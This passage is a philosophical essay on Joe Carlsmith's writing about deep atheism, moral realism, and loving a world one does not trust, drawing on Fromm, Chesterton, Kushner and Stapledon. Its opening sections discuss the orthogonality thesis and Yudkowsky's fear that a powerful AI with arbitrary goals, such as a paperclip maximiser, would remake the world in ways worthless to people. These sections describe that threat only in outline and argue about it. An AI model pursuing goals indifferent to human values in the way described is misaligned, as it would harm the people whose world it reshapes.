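In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith gave the example of a chess engine. However much engineers improve it, it keeps playing chess and never starts helping the meek. He also imagined an agent that cares only about paperclips. It could reflect on its values by asking which bent pieces of metal count as paperclips, but this would not lead it to care about people. Writers on AI call this independence of goals from intelligence the orthogonality thesis.

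The thesis and the prior together lead to Yudkowsky's fear that a powerful AI with arbitrary goals would rearrange the world to suit them, and that the result would probably be worthless to us. On its own, the thesis implies only that a smarter AI need not be a morally better one, and people might still succeed in giving an AI good values. Carlsmith told the students that the problem is ultimately technical rather than philosophical. He added that people don't have to be deep atheists to worry about it, since religious people don't want AI to kill everyone either.

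The reasoning also threatens trust between people. If small differences in values become enormous once an agent can rearrange everything, then a superintelligent version of your mother might build a universe as worthless to you as one full of paperclips. Carlsmith says he has not yet heard an argument that human values would converge.

In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (2026), Łukasz Stafiniak and the AI model Claude argue that Yudkowsky's position is in trouble whether or not people as different as Aztec priests and modern Norwegians would end up agreeing. If they would, human values must be a large target that is hard to miss. If they would not, there is no single target to miss. But an AI could still produce a world that both groups would hate.

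### If morality is objective

Moral realists, who think that morality is objective, can reject the orthogonality thesis. We expect intelligent aliens to agree with us about mathematics. If moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover them and give up its goal of making paperclips.

Carlsmith replies by asking how anyone comes to know these moral truths. If they have no influence on the natural world, then evolution shaped our moral intuitions independently of them, and we have no more reason to trust our intuitions than a paperclip maximiser has to trust its own. If they do influence us through our reason, they should influence other reasoners too, and we should expect clever AIs to become good without special training. Carlsmith notes that few realists are willing to bet on this. Many say instead that an AI might know what is right and not care,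 as people sometimes accept that they should give to charity and then don't. That may be true, but Yudkowsky's fear was that AI would not care.

Carlsmith's deepest experiences of morality feel like perceptions of something already there, and he thinks realism fits them better than his own view does. But he doesn't accept the claim that life would be meaningless without realism as an argument for it, because that is a reason to want realism to be true, not evidence that it is.

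A reader who reviewed the essay two years later thought Carlsmith had not answered the strongest kind of realism. Almost any advanced reasoner would probably use something like numbers, even though numbers don't exist in some inaccessible place outside nature. Moral principles might be similar, with different minds converging on them. The reviewer did not think this would solve the problem of AI risk.

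The comparison is promising but incomplete. Agents need arithmetic for nearly any goal, including making paperclips, but they need rules of fair dealing mostly when they live among others who can help or harm them. An AI much more powerful than everyone else might not be in that position.

Stafiniak and Claude reply differently. They grant that raw problem-solving power can serve any goal, but think it much less plausible that rationality can, since rationality includes examining one's own goals and recognising oneself as one agent among others. This reply faces a difficulty like the one about charity, because a torturer also recognises that his victim has a point of view, and relies on it.

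### Does it make sense to mistrust nature?

One commenter objected that trust and distrust are social emotions, and that anyone who feels either towards nature is treating it as a person. On this view, deep atheism is closer to theism than shallow atheism is, because deep atheists still treat the universe as a parent, though they think it is a bad one.

The objection is fair to some of Carlsmith's language, in which Nature is a "terrible Mother" who eats her babies. But trust can also mean relying on something to turn out well if we leave it alone, as people rely on a bridge. Carlsmith's series of essays opens with Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears for several years and, as Nielsen recounts, declared that he would not die at their claws. A bear killed and ate him. Treadwell had affection for the bears, but his fatal mistake was to predict wrongly what they would do. Deep atheists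 can also state their mistrust as a prediction, without describing Nature as a parent.

Even justified mistrust has drawbacks. Carlsmith cites Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance uses up resources, and that the mere possibility of danger is not enough to justify using them. Carlsmith finds the constant watchfulness of Yudkowsky's fictional characters "grinding and relentless and tiring". He adds that checking someone else's judgement is worthwhile only if you expect to improve on it, so a child who knows less than its parents may do better to trust them.

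A simple formula combines these points. Suppose a harm of size L has probability p, and vigilance would prevent a fraction r of it but impose a burden c. Vigilance is then worthwhile only if p × r × L is greater than c. People who fear AI usually stress how large L is. But for someone with no influence over how companies build AI, r may be close to zero, and constant worry would then be a burden with almost no benefit.

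### Dread about AI

Carlsmith doesn't think AI risk strongly affects him from day to day. But when he talks with people who aren't worried about it, he sometimes begins to see the world as they do, and lets go of a "background tension" he hadn't known he was carrying. He wonders how much more he would relax if he learned that reality was wholly good at bottom.

His relief suggests that fear can become part of how someone sees everything, so that they notice it only when it lifts. It isn't evidence that the unworried people are right. Nielsen, by contrast, is habitually optimistic about the universe, but he writes that the prospect of superintelligent AI is testing that optimism.

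Carlsmith's 2021 essay does not discuss AI, and no one has tested whether it could help anyone with this kind of dread. In the later essay, he describes how his first winter solstice gathering of rationalists, shortly after Donald Trump's election, helped him in a bleak period. The speakers told the audience that things might not be all right and that nobody knew. He was grateful that they did not offer comfort without evidence, and he thought it better "to stand, in honesty, side by side".

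## Loving the world without trusting it

Near the end of *Problems of evil*, Carlsmith tentatively suggests that we might love reality the way some parents love a child whose faults they can see. He draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's distinction between two archetypes of parental love. Father love depends on the child meeting the father's expectations, while mother love doesn't depend on merit and gives the child a sense of security and home. Parents of either sex can show both kinds, so Carlsmith also calls them "assessment love" and "acceptance love".

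Secularists' approval of reality depends on how it turns out, much like a father's love for his child in Fromm's account. Carlsmith wonders whether mother love could be an alternative for people who want to affirm reality as a whole without praising its horrors.

Fromm had a similar idea. As Dewey (2007) explains in a psychology textbook, he thought that people's idea of God develops in stages, and that in the highest stage they see God as everything that exists and love God by loving existence. But for Fromm, the mother stands for nature, the home we come from, while Carlsmith compares us to the mother and nature to the child. That is an odd way to think of something that produced us and could easily kill us.

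### Loyalty instead of approval

Mother love faces the same difficulty as Ginsberg's claim that everything is holy. If a mother's love stays the same whatever the child does, it seems to ignore what the child is like. Carlsmith takes his answer from Katja Grace, who suggested describing the mother as unconditionally loyal. Such a mother cares about the child's virtue as much as the father does, and the child's mistakes hurt her, but she won't give up on the child over them, as he might.

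Carlsmith isn't sure this fits Fromm's archetype. In *The Art of Loving*, Fromm (1956) calls motherly love "unconditional affirmation of the child's life and his needs". Grace's reading is compatible with that definition, since a mother can affirm her child's life and needs without affirming the child's lies.

On her reading, the attitude also guides action, which approval of everything would not. Loyalty to something flawed requires a person to keep paying attention to it and trying to improve it. A loyal person still distinguishes good from bad, but uses the distinction to decide what to fix, not whether to stay.

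Grace herself thinks love is almost never unconditional. In *Mid-conditional love* (2024), she points out that a woman who leaves a man for growing plump and a woman who leaves a man for committing treason both loved conditionally, but not to the same degree. She proposes measuring the difference by how someone reacts to a fault. If Bob gives a bad speech, you might want people to think you barely know him, or you might want to pull him closer and help him do better. Your reaction also depends on the fault. You might help an acquaintance who throws a frisbee badly but back away from him if he kicks a cat.

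One commenter on Grace's post suggested measuring the conditionality of Alice's love for Bob as (N − M)/N, where N is the number of good qualities the most lovable version of Bob would have and M is how many of them the real Bob has. By this formula, if the child of Fromm's mother has only one of the ten qualities she hopes for, her love scores 0.9 for conditionality, even though she would never abandon the child. The formula measures how much she wants the child to change, but loyalty depends on what she does about it, which is what Grace's test measures.

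Other commenters thought love could be unconditional except that the beloved must remain the same individual. If Alice promises to cook Bob dinner at Christmas no matter what, she hasn't promised dinner to every worm. This helps with the hell world, since someone loyal to this world because it is theirs owes nothing to a different possible world, just as a mother doesn't owe her loyalty to every possible child. It helps less if our own world turns out to be a hell, because it would still be ours.

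### Chesterton's patriotism

Carlsmith finds a similar loyalty in *Orthodoxy*, by the Christian writer G. K. Chesterton, who compared his acceptance of the universe to patriotism. Chesterton saw the world as a family fortress, which we have less reason to leave the more miserable it is, and not as a lodging house in Brighton, which guests leave if it is miserable. When we love something, he thought, its gladness is a reason to love it and its sadness is "a reason for loving it more". He wanted people to heartily hate the world and heartily love it, instead of letting the two feelings cancel out.

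Chesterton favors this attitude because he thinks it leads to reform. His example is Pimlico, a part of London that he evidently considered hopeless. Someone who merely disapproves of Pimlico will move to Chelsea, and someone who merely approves of it will leave it as it is. Only a person who loves it for no reason will transform it. He adds that people who love a place for a reason end up defending the reason. A man who loves England for being an empire may overrate how well it governs its subjects, while one who loves it simply for being England can face the facts.

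This describes one kind of patriot well, but plenty of people have loved their country for no reason and excused whatever it did. Chesterton knew of such people and thought they usually did have a reason, often a pedantic one. If every bad patriot turns out to have had a reason, it is hard to see what could count against his theory. He also draws a harsh conclusion from it in the same chapter, calling suicide the worst of sins because it refuses an oath of loyalty to life. This duty of loyalty falls most heavily on the people who suffer most, so it needs some limits.

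Carlsmith doesn't think love and loyalty fully capture what people experience as holiness or reverence. A father can be loyal to a son in prison without finding anything holy in him. So the 2021 proposal is easier to defend than the reverence that caused the problem, but someone who felt that reverence may find the proposal a poor substitute.

### Trust is a forecast

In *Loving a world you don't trust* (June 2024), Carlsmith asks how much a loving person must expect from the world. By trust he means roughly a forecast that something will turn out well. He largely shares the deep atheist's mistrust, but argues that a forecast doesn't settle the rest of a person's attitude. You can love your five-year-old son without trusting him with your finances. Fromm's two parents can see the boy's faults equally clearly and make the same prediction about what he would do with the money, but the mother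 has a softness towards him that doesn't depend on the prediction.

Timothy Treadwell's bears are a harder case of the same kind. Someone can refuse to go near a bear without bear spray and still see a living creature when they look into its eyes. Treadwell misjudged the bears and was killed as a result, but that doesn't show that he was wrong to love them.

In practice, love can bias what people expect. They tend to think well of what they love, as when parents judge their own children too favorably. Carlsmith shows that love and mistrust are compatible, but his examples don't settle the psychological question of whether most people can sustain both.

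Lovecraft and Sagan, whom Carlsmith puts at opposite ends of his spectrum, illustrate the distinction between loving the world and trusting it. Neither expects the universe to look after us, but Lovecraft responds with horror and Sagan with wonder. Lovecraft thought it merciful that the human mind can't piece together everything it knows. He predicted that science would one day reveal a picture so frightening that people would go mad or flee into "a new dark age". Carlsmith compares this flight to entering an experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user pleasant illusions. He places himself near Sagan's end of the spectrum, where loving reality includes wanting contact with it.

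Carlsmith illustrates the neutral middle of the spectrum with a speaker he heard at his university's atheist club, who suggested that atheists could replace the meaning religion provides with an activity like ultimate frisbee. Carlsmith likes frisbee well enough, but he thinks something intense is lost when people stop relating to "the whole story".

Carlsmith admits that dislike of space may suit deep atheism better than his own wonder does. He knows people who don't like the stars because the universe seems too big and cold to them. They have the facts right, so he has no evidence to correct them with. He says Lovecraft seems to be looking at "a different and less beautiful world". Lovecraft may be missing something, or the two men may just have different temperaments.

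### Innocence and forgiveness

An indifferent universe may be easier to love than a malicious one. Carlsmith noticed this while reading *The Selfish Gene*, in which Dawkins describes genes as if they were ruthless schemers who build animals to carry them around. Carlsmith began to resent the genes, then remembered that they don't want anything. A lion's body protects its genes like armour, but the genes have no desire to be protected. If we trace the world's violence back far enough, we reach processes that intend no harm. Carlsmith finds these processes harder to blame, and this makes the world easier for him to love.

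One reader objected that "innocent" is too kind to genes, just as "selfish" is too harsh. Carlsmith agreed that "neither innocent nor guilty" would be less misleading, but he found "innocent" evocative because it suggests that we might care for the thing as well as stop blaming it. The reader has a point. Gravel is also innocent in this sense, but few people love it, so seeing the world as blameless removes an obstacle to loving it without giving us a reason to.

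People often know what they are doing, so Carlsmith can't always appeal to their innocence and turns to forgiveness. His example comes from *Angels in America*, Tony Kushner's play about AIDS in 1980s New York. As Roy Cohn lies dying in hospital, the ghost of Ethel Rosenberg, whom he helped send to the electric chair, comes to see whether she can forgive him, but she can only enjoy his misery. He pretends to be delirious and begs his mother to sing to him. When Ethel takes pity on him and sings, he springs up to gloat, and then dies. His nurse, Belize, asks Louis, a secular Jew who also hates Cohn, to say Kaddish, the Jewish prayer for the dead. Louis can't remember it, so Ethel's ghost supplies the words. Both end the prayer with "you son of a bitch".

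The insult shows that they can pray for Cohn without thinking any better of him. Carlsmith hears in their voices grief for the whole world that produced Cohn. He also concedes that forgiveness is easier after a victory, and that it can be the wrong response to evil that is still winning.

Ivan Karamazov adds another limit. He says the mother of the murdered boy may forgive the killer for her own suffering, but has no right to forgive him for her son's. Kushner's scene stays within this limit because one of Cohn's victims is there to speak for herself, but forgiving the world on behalf of everyone it has hurt goes beyond it.

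### Fighting what is bad

Carlsmith doesn't want love to weaken the fight against what is bad. He admires Yudkowsky's readiness to say that some things are simply bad, with nothing sacred about them, and to call death an enemy. He thinks the right response to something dark is sometimes to understand it and then kill it, and that we must often act before we understand. His examples are cancer cells and invading Nazi soldiers. At the Second World War memorial in Washington, he saw a wall of four thousand gold stars, each standing for a hundred American dead. He writes that this is "not a yin thing", and that he doesn't want to forget it.

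His best example of someone who both loves and fights is the hero of Kushner's play, Prior Walter, who has AIDS at a time when it is almost always fatal. Prior goes to heaven, where his symptoms vanish and the angels tell him death would be a mercy. He asks them for more life instead, and advises them to sue God if God ever comes back. Then he returns to earth and to his illness, because "the earth's my home". Ivan also turns down heaven, but because of what happened on earth rather than a wish to go back there.

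Carlsmith also argues that fighting changes what there is to love. We don't yet know how good reality is, partly because we have seen so little of it and partly because the answer depends in part on our choices. People are parts of reality, so when they act justly, reality contains more justice. In his words, "we are creating God as we go", where "God" means reality as a whole.

This is true, but how much it matters depends on how much of reality we can affect. Nothing we do now will help the serf boy in Ivan's story. *Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil*, a LessWrong post that discusses Carlsmith, raises a more exotic difficulty. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Even if we make our own branch fairer, we will have failed in others. Carlsmith's claim is therefore a stronger reason to act well than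 to have a favorable view of reality as a whole.

### Loyalty to hell

Carlsmith says we should destroy hell, not be loyal to it. We could love its inhabitants and what it might have been, but we couldn't love what it is without betraying our own hearts. He concludes that father love, which judges, has its place too, and that most loyalties need limits.

That seems right, but it makes the loyalty conditional. Chesterton said that the more miserable the fortress is, the less we should leave it, but Carlsmith would tear the fortress down if the world were hell. The advice has to change somewhere between our world and hell, and Carlsmith doesn't say where. This matters in practice because life on a factory farm may already be close to hell for the animals there.

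Carlsmith hints, without developing the idea, that loyalty to the world could be defended as loyalty to its inhabitants. A reformer who closes a brutal prison may act out of loyalty to the prisoners, and someone who destroyed hell could do so out of loyalty to the damned. But a secularist can also be loyal to the damned without having any attitude towards reality as a whole.

### Can anyone love the worst evils?

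According to *Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil*, mother love doesn't seem to help, because "horrendous evil is simply unlovable". The post cites the philosopher Emily Qureshi-Hurst, who thinks some evils, such as slow death by starvation, are too bad for any amount of good to outweigh. Many worlds would make the problem worse, since at least one version of every person would live the worst life possible for them.

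According to Yao (2020), in *Grace and Alienation*, Julia Driver defends a duty not to love vicious people. Lord, by contrast, argues in *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses* that everyone shares a feature that makes them lovable. Lord's view would cover Roy Cohn but not a famine, which isn't a person and so lacks the feature.

The best reply builds on Carlsmith's claim that bad things can be simply bad. To use an example that is not his, parents of a child with leukaemia want every cancerous cell dead because they love the child. Someone could likewise love the world and find nothing to love in a famine. The reply works as long as we can separate what we love from what is wrong with it. This is hard to do with natural selection, which was also the hard case for Nagasawa's grateful atheists.

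Carlsmith prefers an alternative from *Star Maker*, a 1937 novel by Olaf Stapledon. The narrator leaves an English hillside, travels through the whole history of the cosmos and finally meets its creator, who watches every life with complete understanding and helps nobody. The narrator protests that no glory could redeem such agony, but he worships anyway. Carlsmith takes from this that we can see reality as horribly unjust and pity its victims while also contemplating its beauty. This demands less than love does, since we can find a storm beautiful without being loyal to it.

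Stapledon's novel is less comforting than the post suggests. When the narrator worships, contemplation has mastered pity, and the creator's mood includes "cruel delight in the contemplation of every horror". Canavan (2016) argues in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration* that Stapledon never found the consolation he was looking for in the book. Canavan found what seem to be early notes for it, in which Stapledon headed a page with the question of how to face it all and left the rest blank. Stapledon returned to the same problem in his later books.

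An author's failure to console himself doesn't refute his outlook. But contemplation is mainly available to people who are watching suffering rather than undergoing it, since a person who is starving to death can hardly stand back and admire the world as a whole.

### Making peace with a captor

A reader of *Problems of evil* called its proposal the "Stockholm-syndrome solution", after the attachment some hostages form to their captors. The reader wrote that we have only one reality and no choice about it, so we decide we had better believe it is good, and poetic language helps us feel that it is.

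Carlsmith's later distinction between trust and love answers most of this objection. Hostages go wrong when they start to believe their captor means well or stop wanting to escape. Carlsmith asks for neither, since he still expects what the deep atheist expects and wants to keep fighting. The hostage comparison also requires a captor, and there is none if no mind designed the world.

The reader could still say that we love the world only because we depend on it. This need not discredit the love, since small children love their parents partly for the same reason. A fairer test is whether the love leads someone to excuse harm, though this test is not Carlsmith's. The warning about poetic language is harder to dismiss, and Carlsmith himself worries that writing about receptiveness makes it easy to say "soft and blurry and pretty things".

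### Is loyalty to reality idle?

The reader who felt "stuck with reality" had a simpler doubt, that a promise to stay seems empty if nobody can leave. Chesterton agreed that nobody can leave but drew the opposite conclusion. He said we belong to the world before we can ask whether it is nice to belong to it, so our loyalty has to come before our approval.

A better reply is that people can leave in a sense, by no longer paying attention. Lovecraft's dark age and an experience machine would both be ways to do this. Carlsmith opposes both, though he doesn't present this as an answer to the reader. A family is similar, in that nobody can stop being their brother's sibling, but it still matters to him whether they visit.

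A reader could object that concern for other people already gives us reason to pay attention and to help, so loyalty to reality adds nothing. That may be true for many people. The proposal has more to offer someone like Prior, who tells the angels that people "live past hope". He doesn't expect things to turn out well, so he can't base his wish to go on living on that expectation.
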